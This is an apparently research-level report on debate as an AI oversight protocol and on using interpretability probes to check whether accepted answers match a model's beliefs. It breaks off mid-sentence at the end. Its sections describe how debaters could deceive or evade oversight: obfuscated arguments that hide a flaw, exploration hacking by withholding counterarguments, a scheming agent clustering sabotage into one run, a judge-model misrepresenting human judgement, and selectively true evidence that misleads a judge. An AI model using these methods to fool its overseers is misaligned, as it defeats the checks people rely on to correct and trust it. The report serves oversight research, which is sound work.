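# Using interpretability to check whether debate and other oversight protocols elicit honest answers

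## What debate is for, and why a verdict does not show that an answer was honest

Debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their human supervisors. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question before a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, whose verdict determines their reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Debate is the best-known oversight protocol, a fixed procedure by which a weaker judge evaluates or trains a more capable AI system.

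Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model, gives separate evidence about the same systems. If researchers could read from a model's internal state whether it believes what it says, they could use this to check an oversight protocol. After a judge has decided a debate, for example, they could check whether the model that gave the winning answer believed it.

### Why a judge needs a protocol

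Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good output from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that when raters cannot do this, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is.

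Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much help the human needs. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on sight. In harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the judge to notice, and a second AI system might help by pointing them out. But the criticism may itself be flawed, and so may the reply to it. Debate lets this exchange continue until it reaches a question the judge can decide.

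People do poorly without such help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false claims, and people with little confidence in their own view found the two equally persuasive. False claims were relatively less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, since 45% of the initial answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

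### One debate, from question to reward

In the standard example, two agents, Alice and Bob, answer the question "Where should I go on vacation?" Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. A judge who stopped here might pick Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice then says that Bali is out because the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply that she expects to change the judge's mind, she resigns, the judge picks Bali, and Bob gets the reward. The game is zero-sum, so Alice loses what Bob gains. Over many such games, training pushes each agent towards whatever makes it win.

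The verdict can reflect how confident the judge is. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a version of debate in which a judge who is 75% confident in one answer gives its defender a small positive reward and the opponent a small negative one.

Debate saves effort because the debaters follow one line of argument about Alaska and Bali down to a point the judge can settle, rather than listing every consideration. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) illustrates this with a pull request, which is a proposed change to code. The debaters narrow their disagreement to which version of a software library the production system runs. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the change.

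Debate relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, an agent's best strategy for winning is to tell the truth. The reward still goes to the answer the judge approves when the claim fails, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines when debate tracks the truth. A verdict alone shows only which side the judge found more convincing.

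### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To find out whether the opponent adds anything, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline and tested both protocols with people in every role. The questions were about long science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In debate, two debaters defended opposite answers, one of them correct, and could support their claims with short quotations that the software verified. The judge gave a probability for each answer every round and received a small penalty for continuing. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on their side, so a judge who ended at 75% to 25% gave one debater about −0.4 and the other −2.

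In consultancy, a single expert defended a randomly chosen answer, which was wrong half the time. The expert had twice as much space per turn as each debater, to keep the amount of argument equal to that in debate. Judges reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy.

The random assignment makes consultancy a deliberately harsh stand-in for RLHF, because an ordinary model would argue for the right answer more than half the time. Still, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who questions a chatbot and then decides whether to accept its answer is in a consultancy.

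Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also studied open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. The judges, mostly weaker language models, were about as convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. With an opponent present, they rejected wrong answers much more often, but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

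### Correct answers and honest answers

The accuracy figures above measure how often the judge reached the correct answer, whatever the model believed. An answer is honest if it matches the model's belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by comparing a language model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing those beliefs with the facts. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept as true.

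Ren and colleagues use "belief" to mean whatever a model answers consistently when nothing in the prompt gives it a reason to lie. They leave open whether models believe things in the human sense.

The answer the judge accepts can therefore go right or wrong in two independent ways. Suppose the judge has accepted "yes" as the answer to whether a code change is safe to merge.

| | The model believes the accepted answer | The model does not believe it |
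|---|---|---|
| **The accepted answer is true** | The model checked the change, found no fault, and there is none. | The model wrongly took a harmless line for a fault, argued "yes" anyway to win, and was right by accident. |
| **The accepted answer is false** | The change has a fault that the model overlooked. | The model found the fault, kept quiet about it, and won. |

Scoring verdicts against known answers shows whether they are correct (the rows of this table), but not whether the debater was honest (the columns). A lie detector, which classifies whether a statement is a lie for the model in question, separates only the columns. Even a flawless one would not flag the overlooked fault, because a model that missed the fault is not lying about it. A listener at Bowman's talk raised the case of two debaters who are confidently wrong because both lack the right theory, and who may produce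 a convincing argument that neither can refute. Bowman replied that the human judge has to check the evidence and the logic, not just decide who argued better.

Accuracy and honesty also differ in practice. Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60). A protocol tested only for correct verdicts could therefore look better with each generation of models just because the debaters are more accurate, even if they are no more honest.

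Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, push this to its limit with an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust, in which the model picks any answer and the judge always believes it. The model they tried on a sample of school mathematics problems chose the correct answer over 90% of the time, so the credulous judge would score very well while supervising nothing. They propose to measure what honesty earns instead:

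agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and *p*(false) is the same probability for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29, and an agent does better by arguing for the truth. This difference is a better test of incentives than accuracy is, but it still requires questions with known answers and doesn't take into account what the model believes.

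The literature does not distinguish "honest" from "correct". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines a structured argument that a system trained by debate would be safe to use, defines honesty as outputting correct answers. In that paper, "honest" therefore refers to the rows of the table.

Even in the top left cell, a correct verdict and locally accurate statements do not control what other information the transcript conveys or how its framing affects the judge's later decisions (*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, 2026).

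### Activations and probes

Ren and colleagues test a model's beliefs using only its text. They ask the model the same thing three times in neutral terms, add two indirect questions for yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the answers disagree. A model that gave the same false answer every time would pass as honest. An internal check, which tests honesty using a model's activations or weights as well as its text, might catch such a model.

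A language model's weights are the numbers set during training. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and the text it is processing. Every layer of the model produces a long list of activations for each token (a word or part of a word). If these lists differ systematically between lies and honest statements, a simple program may learn to distinguish them.

A probe is such a program: a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a property. A common form multiplies each number in the list by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

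score = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are what the probe has learned, and σ is the function that squeezes any number into that range. The user picks a threshold, and a score above it counts as an alarm. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built probes of this kind for deception in a version of Meta's Llama model and, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, tried them on transcripts in which a model hides insider trading. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may or may not be dishonesty.

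An internal check could enter a debate at three points. One is after the verdicts are in. An auditor can let the protocol run as usual, record the activations, and apply the probe to them afterward. The result doesn't affect what the debaters or the judge do, so the check stays independent of what it tests, but it comes too late to prevent anything.

The judge could also see the probe's score alongside the arguments during the debate. A good probe would then help on exactly the questions the judge cannot check, but a false alarm could turn the judge against an honest debater. Because the verdict would partly depend on the probe, the probe could no longer serve as independent evidence that the verdict was sound.

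The most far-reaching use of a probe is to help set the debater's reward. The debater would lose reward whenever the probe flagged its statements, so training would favour anything that avoids flags, which might be honesty or a way of lying that the probe misses. Buhl and colleagues suggest that arguments from a model's internals could support arguments from debate training, because independent arguments can compensate for each other's flaws. Including the probe in the reward makes the two kinds of argument less independent.

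### Assigned sides, and what to count

Most debate experiments assign the sides, so a debater told to defend a false answer argues against its belief by design. If a lie detector flags that debater, the alarm is at most evidence that the detector works, and it doesn't show whether the protocol failed. Counting alarms is therefore not enough to test the protocol.

The original debate proposal did not require assigned sides. Irving and colleagues let both players choose what to argue for, including the same answer, and stress that nobody is forced to lie. In their own experiments, however, they made one player honest and the other a liar, reasoning that if the honest player beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy. Bowman also argues for assigning sides, because we should not presume that the answer a model picks when asked is the one its evidence best supports.

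Research on deception detectors has a related difficulty. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, and their best probes told the two apart more than 90% of the time. The models were in a position much like that of a debater assigned a side. They caution that such arguments may not capture true deception, since the prompt asked for them.

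Suppose two copies of one model debate questions that each have two possible answers, and the model always believes one of them. Each copy is assigned a different answer to defend. A perfect detector of debaters defending answers they don't believe would flag exactly one copy in every debate, even if the judge decided at random. The number of flags therefore doesn't show how well the judge is doing. It is more informative to count how often the judge accepts the answer the model disbelieves, which might be in 16 of 100 debates.

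The quantity of interest is therefore how often accepted answers contradict what the model believes:

contradiction rate = accepted answers the model disbelieves ÷ accepted answers on which it has a belief

A high rate does not always mean that the protocol is at fault. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer that the model gives when asked directly, and an opponent, which is the same model in the main experiments, must defend the other answer. The model's direct answer was wrong on 12% to 29% of questions, depending on the type of task. When the judge sided with the opponent on one of these questions, the accepted answer was true but contradicted the model's stated belief (the top right cell of the table). A perfect detector would have raised an alarm in these cases, even though debate had corrected the model's error.

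The contradiction rate should be reported alongside accuracy when the correct answers are known. It is still useful when they aren't, because it gives an upper limit on how often lies succeed. If a trustworthy detector found contradictions in 2% of accepted answers, at most 2% could be successful lies, but any number of the others could be honest mistakes.

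## Theory: what debate guarantees, and which gaps are left to internal checks

Researchers have proved several guarantees about debate, but none ensures that honest debaters always win. Each depends on assumptions about the debaters, the judge or the kind of argument, and some of these assumptions may be impossible to confirm without access to a model's internals.

### The 2018 result and optimal play

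To study what debate could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Computer scientists usually consider such algorithms feasible. Alone, this judge can answer only the questions in the class P. If an AI system gives it a solution to check, such as a completed puzzle, it can answer the questions in the class NP, which includes P.

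An opponent extends the range further. With one statement from Alice and one reply from Bob, Alice can win if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

where *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's statement, *y* is Bob's reply, and *H* = 1 means that the judge sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge before whom optimal play gives the correct answer.

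Suppose Alice claims to know exactly how many prime numbers there are below 2²⁰⁰, which is about 10⁶⁰. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. She then has to split that half in the same way. After about 200 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge does only some addition and subtraction and one primality test, but Alice can't win with a false total.

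Optimal play means each debater finds a winning move whenever one exists. In this example, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted, so he has to be able to count the primes himself. The best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite would need roughly 10³⁰ steps. Their theorem allows this because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. They present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. A debater with unlimited power would also know every answer, so its honest answer would always be the correct one.

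*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) points out that the original debate framework needs an honest debater who can simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. The paper's own protocol works for debaters with realistic computing power, but it loses most of the savings in effort that made debate attractive, because the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge. For a code change, this would mean documentation that explains every piece of the code and answers every plausible criticism in advance.

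### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate is recursive. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and the debaters then repeat the process on one of them. When the debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest debater can win this kind of debate with an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even if both know that one exists.

The usual example is a debate about whether a number, such as 8,051, is prime. Alice claims that it is, although it equals 83 × 97. Any number that isn't prime has a factor no larger than its square root, so she splits the possible factors into 2–30, 31–60 and 61–89 and claims that none of these ranges contains a factor. Bob finds 83, disputes her claim about the last range and wins.

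Now suppose the number has several hundred digits and is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can still quickly learn that it isn't prime by using the Miller–Rabin test. But the test doesn't give them the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Bob knows that one of Alice's ranges contains a factor but can only guess which. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves into a range without a factor, where everything Alice says is true.

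If Alice makes *q* subclaims in each of *d* rounds and only one per round is false, Bob has a 1/*q*ᵈ chance of finding the flaw by guessing. With ten subclaims and six rounds, that is one in a million, so training would need about a million debates for Bob to catch the lie once. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, such arguments also arose naturally in earlier experiments, so some kinds of debate training may converge to them.

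Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If there are ten ranges and the factor is equally likely to be in any of them, she should regard each claim that a range doesn't contain it as 90% likely to be true. A lie detector applied to one of those claims would have little to detect. But a good detector should flag her answer, "the number is prime", because she has run the test and knows the answer is false. An internal check that looks only at the steps of an argument could therefore miss a lie that a check on the accepted answer would reveal.

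### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator, and a debate runs as follows:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and then splits the claim into subclaims.
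3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice gains if these new estimates point to an error in the direction she predicted, and loses if they point the other way.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process on it.
5. In the last round, the human judge's answer takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose that Alice again makes ten claims about ranges, and one is false. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime, since he holds that exactly one of the ten is wrong. The judge can check the ranges directly, and Alice picks one at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low. She gains 0.1 (the gap between 90% and certainty) if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, and to do better she would have to know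 which claim is false.

The general theorem is that for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward at most proportional to how often her answers are correct, plus a small margin. He needs only moderately more computing power than she does if each round has few subclaims, but the bound on his size contains the factor 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that consults the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would still have to find him.

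The protocol also requires honest arguments to be stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim has a probability of at most δ of being wrong. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then has a probability of at most ρ × δ of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that a majority do, ρ is 4, because overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies. In a proof with 100 steps that all have to hold, ρ is 100. A 1% chance of error at each step could make the conclusion false every time, if exactly one step were wrong each time but not always the same one.

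Stability is necessary because Bob's defence against obfuscated arguments also works against honest ones. Given a correct proof of 100 steps, he can give each step a 99% chance of being correct, insist that exactly one is wrong and deny the conclusion. His estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can't gain much from correcting it. The protocol can't distinguish this proof from an obfuscated argument with the same structure, and Alice loses on average with either. This makes the protocol safe, but useless for true conclusions that have no stable argument. Alice needs only one stable argument to win, even if many unstable ones exist.

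Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, claimed that a stable argument is always possible given enough independent pieces of evidence, but that a human judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. Their post predates a correction to the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined the project found that the original definition of stability was wrong and replaced it in the corrected version, dated July 2026.

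Beth Barnes, who described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, admired the proof but wrote in her reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving that the protocol doesn't solve her original examples. She thought the difficulty was always telling large honest arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled just by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also doubted that even a better protocol would bring out everything a model knows, because a model may know things it can't support with an argument humans can follow.

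Another reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power. He suggested using similar models and letting Bob attend to Alice's thoughts or her context, and said that the argument fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model. If "thoughts" includes activations as well as written reasoning, Bob would be reading Alice's internals, and the guarantee would depend on how well he could read them.

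### An opponent who need not know where the flaw is

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true or false. Bob can then object that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that its ρ exceeds an agreed limit. The objection is checked by calculation, and if it is correct, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob draws a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, the judge checks one simple claim.

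Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be unsound or fail to support it, so a paper drawn at random from the 66 will be one of them more than a quarter of the time. If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper would overturn it. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him win by objecting instead.

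Over *d* rounds, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, but 293 repetitions raise it to 99%. Checking every branch of the same argument would mean judging 99³ claims, or almost a million.

The new guarantee is stronger in two ways. The earlier one holds on average over many questions, so a trained debater might still lie on a small fraction of them. The protocol of Li and colleagues makes honesty the best policy on every question. Honesty is also the best policy whatever the opponent does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob needs a strategy tailored to his particular Alice. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though so far the case is purely theoretical.

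Bob now only has to understand how Alice's conclusion depends on her subclaims, not know what she knows, so Irving's condition about shared knowledge is no longer needed. The restriction to stable arguments remains, and Li and colleagues show that it is hard to avoid. They prove that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking the human questions needs on the order of ρᵈ questions to find a flaw.

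Their proof covers a checker who can question the human and exchange messages with Alice, but not one who can also read from Alice's activations which of her subclaims she disbelieves. Such a reading could locate a flaw that Alice knows about without a random search. It wouldn't help with the several-hundred-digit number, because Alice doesn't know where the factor is.

### A safety case built on debate

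A protocol with a proof is still only one part of an argument that a trained system is safe. Buhl and colleagues sketch the rest for one scenario, in which an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs for perhaps twelve hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The argument makes four claims:

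1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate does not rise above a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Nobody can check the error rate directly, because the questions are too hard for the judge. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure that explores every possible argument and counterargument and consults a human about each line. They argue that this procedure would mostly produce true answers and that a good debate protocol gives nearly the same results with far less work. Obfuscated arguments could undermine the second claim, because a single debate might miss a flaw that exploring every line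 would expose.

To keep the error rate from rising, they propose online training, which continues while the system is in use. Debates evaluate every answer and action, and the developers regularly retrain the model on the outcomes. As an additional check on the finished paper, a version of the model trained for the purpose holds several debates about whether it contains untrue claims, and the developers use the paper only if it passes all of them.

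The last claim depends on a low-stakes setting, where a few wrong decisions can do only a little damage before the next retraining. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that every remaining mistake is part of a coordinated plan. Safety then depends on whether the agent can make enough mistakes in one run to carry out the plan. Suppose that a run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.5%, and effective sabotage takes at least 50 bad actions. The agent then makes five mistakes per run on average. If mistakes are independent, 50 in one run is practically impossible. But a scheming agent might make 50 mistakes in one run out of ten and none in the other nine, which would still average five per run. The argument therefore requires evidence about how mistakes cluster, as well as a low average error rate. Whether a lie detector could supply that evidence or help to bound ε depends on how accurate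 the detector is.

The argument fails in high-stakes settings, where a single mistake could be a disaster and retraining would come too late. Even in low-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues do not think current techniques are good enough to make a strong case.

### Exploration hacking

The safety case describes a major gap in its claim about training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. In exploration hacking, a model avoids high-reward strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. A debater might hold back a good counterargument because it doesn't want humans to know about it.

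Suppose Alice proposes a code change with a hidden fault. Bob notices the fault and would win the debate by pointing it out, but he never does. The judge accepts the change, and neither debater's reward improves with more training. From the debaters' behavior and rewards, this looks the same as an equilibrium in which Bob has nothing to point out, but the theorems about equilibrium wouldn't apply to these two debaters.

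Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not passing up substantial reward. In May 2025 they did not know how to get one and wrote that they "strongly expect that novel whitebox techniques will be necessary", meaning techniques that use a model's internals.

One of their candidates is a heuristic explanation, which is a formal but less strict alternative to a proof of why a network behaves as it does. If researchers could derive one for a trained debater, they might use it to predict whether the debater's reward stopped rising because it had reached equilibrium or because it had failed to explore. Another candidate is singular learning theory, which mathematically relates the geometry around a network's trained weights to what the network has learned. Researchers would use it to estimate how the network would respond to small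 changes in its training data. If a little additional data would raise the reward far more than expected, the model may have been avoiding what it would have learned from that data.

Interpretability might also help to find "bad contexts", inputs that would make the model answer differently from how it answers in training. Buhl and colleagues hope that finding them could help in high-stakes settings too, because developers could use these inputs to make training more like deployment.

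Other candidates need no access to internals:

- Developers could train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- They could sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best. If this earns more than the debater does, the debater is probably leaving reward untouched.
- They could build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault, and test whether methods that force exploration work on them.
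- They could freeze Alice and keep training Bob to beat her. If her reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was not holding back.

Freezing Alice shows why it is hard to rely on behaviour alone. If Bob is the one who avoids the winning counterargument, more training may not change this, and Alice's steady reward would be falsely reassuring. The trusted model is likely to be less capable than the debater, so it may miss the strategies that matter most, and the reward it finds is only a lower limit on what is available.

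A lie detector wouldn't provide an exploration guarantee either. It classifies statements, so it would miss Bob's silence about the fault. An auditor could ask him directly whether he knows of a fault and run the detector on his reply, but would first have to think of the question. The more general problem is reading out latent knowledge, which is information that a model holds internally and may not state. Buhl and colleagues see an advantage in asking about reward instead, because this avoids defining vague notions such as scheming. But both approaches require looking inside the model, and the methods for doing so were not yet reliable when they wrote.

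### Judge bias and selective truth

All these theorems treat the human's final answers as correct. Random mistakes by judges should average out over many debates and so do limited harm, but systematic mistakes don't average out. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by what they already believe rather than by whether it is valid. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects.

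A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving described how this could defeat the estimator. Suppose people always find claims with a negative tone improbable, and Alice words her subclaims to exploit this. If Bob gives his true estimates, he loses when the human disagrees with him. If he predicts the human's biased answers, his estimates contradict one another, and Alice collects the reward for inconsistency. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. Even the imaginary procedure that explores every argument would give wrong answers if the people it consulted were biased. In practice, an AI model that imitates human judges would decide many debates, and Buhl and colleagues note that this model might misrepresent human judgement on purpose.

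The judge can also reach the correct verdict but be misled about something else. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is. She could prove this in many ways, but she picks evidence that also suggests someone neglected the maintenance. Every statement she makes is true, and Bob has no reason to object because nobody asked about maintenance.

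The paper analyses this for doubly-efficient debate, the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Alice reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and Bob can challenge reports that are too far off. Suppose that she wants to reveal a hidden fact with two possible values. She raises every report by a small amount Δ for one value and lowers it by Δ for the other. If Δ is small enough, Bob has no grounds for a challenge, and her chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of what the underlying computation would give. Over *T* steps, the information in the transcript grows at least in proportion to

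min(1, Δ² × *T*)

so a bias too small to matter in any single step can add up to a clear signal.

The constants in the theorem suggest that this would take a very long debate. Under its most permissive setting, the result about winning covers only Δ below 1/2,400, so Δ² × *T* doesn't reach 1 until after more than five million steps. A debater who chooses which evidence to present, as Alice does with the bridge, could mislead a judge much sooner, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

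The proposed remedy is to let Bob also challenge the average error over the last *W* steps. Averaging partly cancels random errors but not a constant bias, so with *W* = 100 he can detect a bias about a tenth as large as before. An honest Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias exceeds the new threshold wins less than 1% of the time. The remedy gives the judge more work and stops only this way of leaking information.

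Buhl and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in debates about research papers. A debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss claims that are true but misleading, and an agent could do harm over time through many small choices of this kind. They expect that debating each action in the datacentre would help somewhat, and that solving the problem may require other methods.

### Which failures a model's belief would expose

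The analysis in the following table is original to this report. It assumes an auditor can tell without error whether the winning debater believes the accepted answer and each of its own statements, which no current method can do.

| Failure | Would knowing the belief expose it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Obfuscated argument** | Yes, if the debater knows that its answer is false | The accepted answer contradicts its belief. The individual steps may not, because the debater doesn't know which of them is wrong. |
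| **Exploration hacking** | Only in part | If the winner also knows about the fault that its opponent kept quiet about, the accepted answer contradicts its belief. But beliefs about an answer don't show whether training missed a strategy that would have earned more. |
| **Honest error** | No | The debater believes its false answer, so there is no contradiction to find. |
| **Judge bias** | Only if the debater knows that the judge is wrong | A debater that exploits the bias disbelieves the accepted answer. One that shares the bias, perhaps from its training data, believes it. |
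| **Selective truth** | No | The answer and all the statements match the debater's beliefs. The auditor would need to know why it chose them. |

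## Theory: reading out what the model knows as a test of the accepted answer

To compare an accepted answer with the model's belief, an auditor needs a way to find out what the model believes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this is hard. It asks how to train a model to report what it knows about things that people can't observe, a problem usually called ELK.

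### The diamond in the vault

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part, the predictor, takes a video of the vault and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so a plan that protects the diamond may look the same to people as one that lets a thief swap it for a fake.

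If the camera will keep showing a diamond only because a thief has tampered with it, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict accurately. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions in ordinary language. They imagine training it on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

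Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator translates the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the direct translator checks whether the diamond is at a point inside the vault. The human simulator uses only the videos and the planned actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

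| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases all resemble the first two rows, where the reporters agree, so good training results don't show which reporter the developers have. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because the simulator, unlike the direct translator, reproduces those mistakes.

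### The same ambiguity after a debate

A probe that checks a debate is a simple kind of reporter. Suppose researchers train one to predict whether a code change is safe, using changes that engineers have checked thoroughly. The probe may pick up the model's own belief about the change, or it may pick up the model's estimate of what an engineer would think. Debate training makes such an estimate useful to the model because the reward depends on the judge's opinion.

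Suppose the researchers apply the probe to 100 accepted answers, 16 of which the winning debater disbelieves. A perfect probe for the debater's belief would flag those 16, but a probe for the debater's estimate of the judge's opinion would flag almost none, because the judge accepted all 100. The researchers would then measure a contradiction rate near 0% instead of 16%, and this underestimate would grow as the debaters got better at misleading the judge.

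Examining the network by hand doesn't avoid the problem. A researcher might find a neuron that is active whenever there is a diamond in the room, but the neuron could instead represent "a human thinks there is a diamond". Christiano and colleagues think its connections to other neurons might settle which it represents in a case this simple. They worry more about concepts that correspond to a complicated function of many activations, because a flexible enough reporter could construct the concept people are looking for even if the model doesn't use it.

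One remedy is to train on cases that fool the judge but not the person who supplies the labels. In the vault, a trusted person could tamper with the camera in a way that other people would miss, and then label the result. Debates about hidden stories provide similar cases, since the researchers can read the story and the judge can't. A probe for the judge's opinion would do badly on these cases, but a probe for what a reader of the story would conclude would still do perfectly. Better labels therefore rule out probes that track what less informed people would believe, but the ambiguity returns on questions that none of the labellers can answer. For example, the system in the vault might exploit a physical effect in transistors that no human knows about.

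### Knowledge that debate may not bring out

Debate might produce even better labels, because the debaters could teach people what they need to know. But Christiano and colleagues conclude that debate and similar methods wouldn't solve ELK even if they overcame all their other problems.

The predictor learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. Debaters have to convey knowledge through arguments that people can follow, and nothing guarantees that they can keep up with what the predictor learns at a similar cost. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The model that can also explain could well be much more expensive to train. A debater might therefore know a protein's shape but have no argument for it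 that a judge could assess.

In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes mentions another of Christiano's examples, unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without training on any translated text. Such a model might translate a sentence correctly but have no evidence for the translation except that it fits the rest of its training text.

On questions like these, a direct translator would be more useful than debate because it would report what the model knows without the model having to argue for it. An auditor could then discover that the accepted answer contradicts what the model knows. But nobody can confirm on these same questions that the auditor has a direct translator.

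A further difficulty is that the model may not use human concepts at all. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that predicts society from principles that never refer to individual people's beliefs. *Natural Latents* (2025) proves when a human concept must be translatable. Take two observations, such as the readings of a camera and of a scale under the diamond. A person explains them with a concept *H*, and the model explains them with an internal variable *M*. The theorem makes two assumptions:

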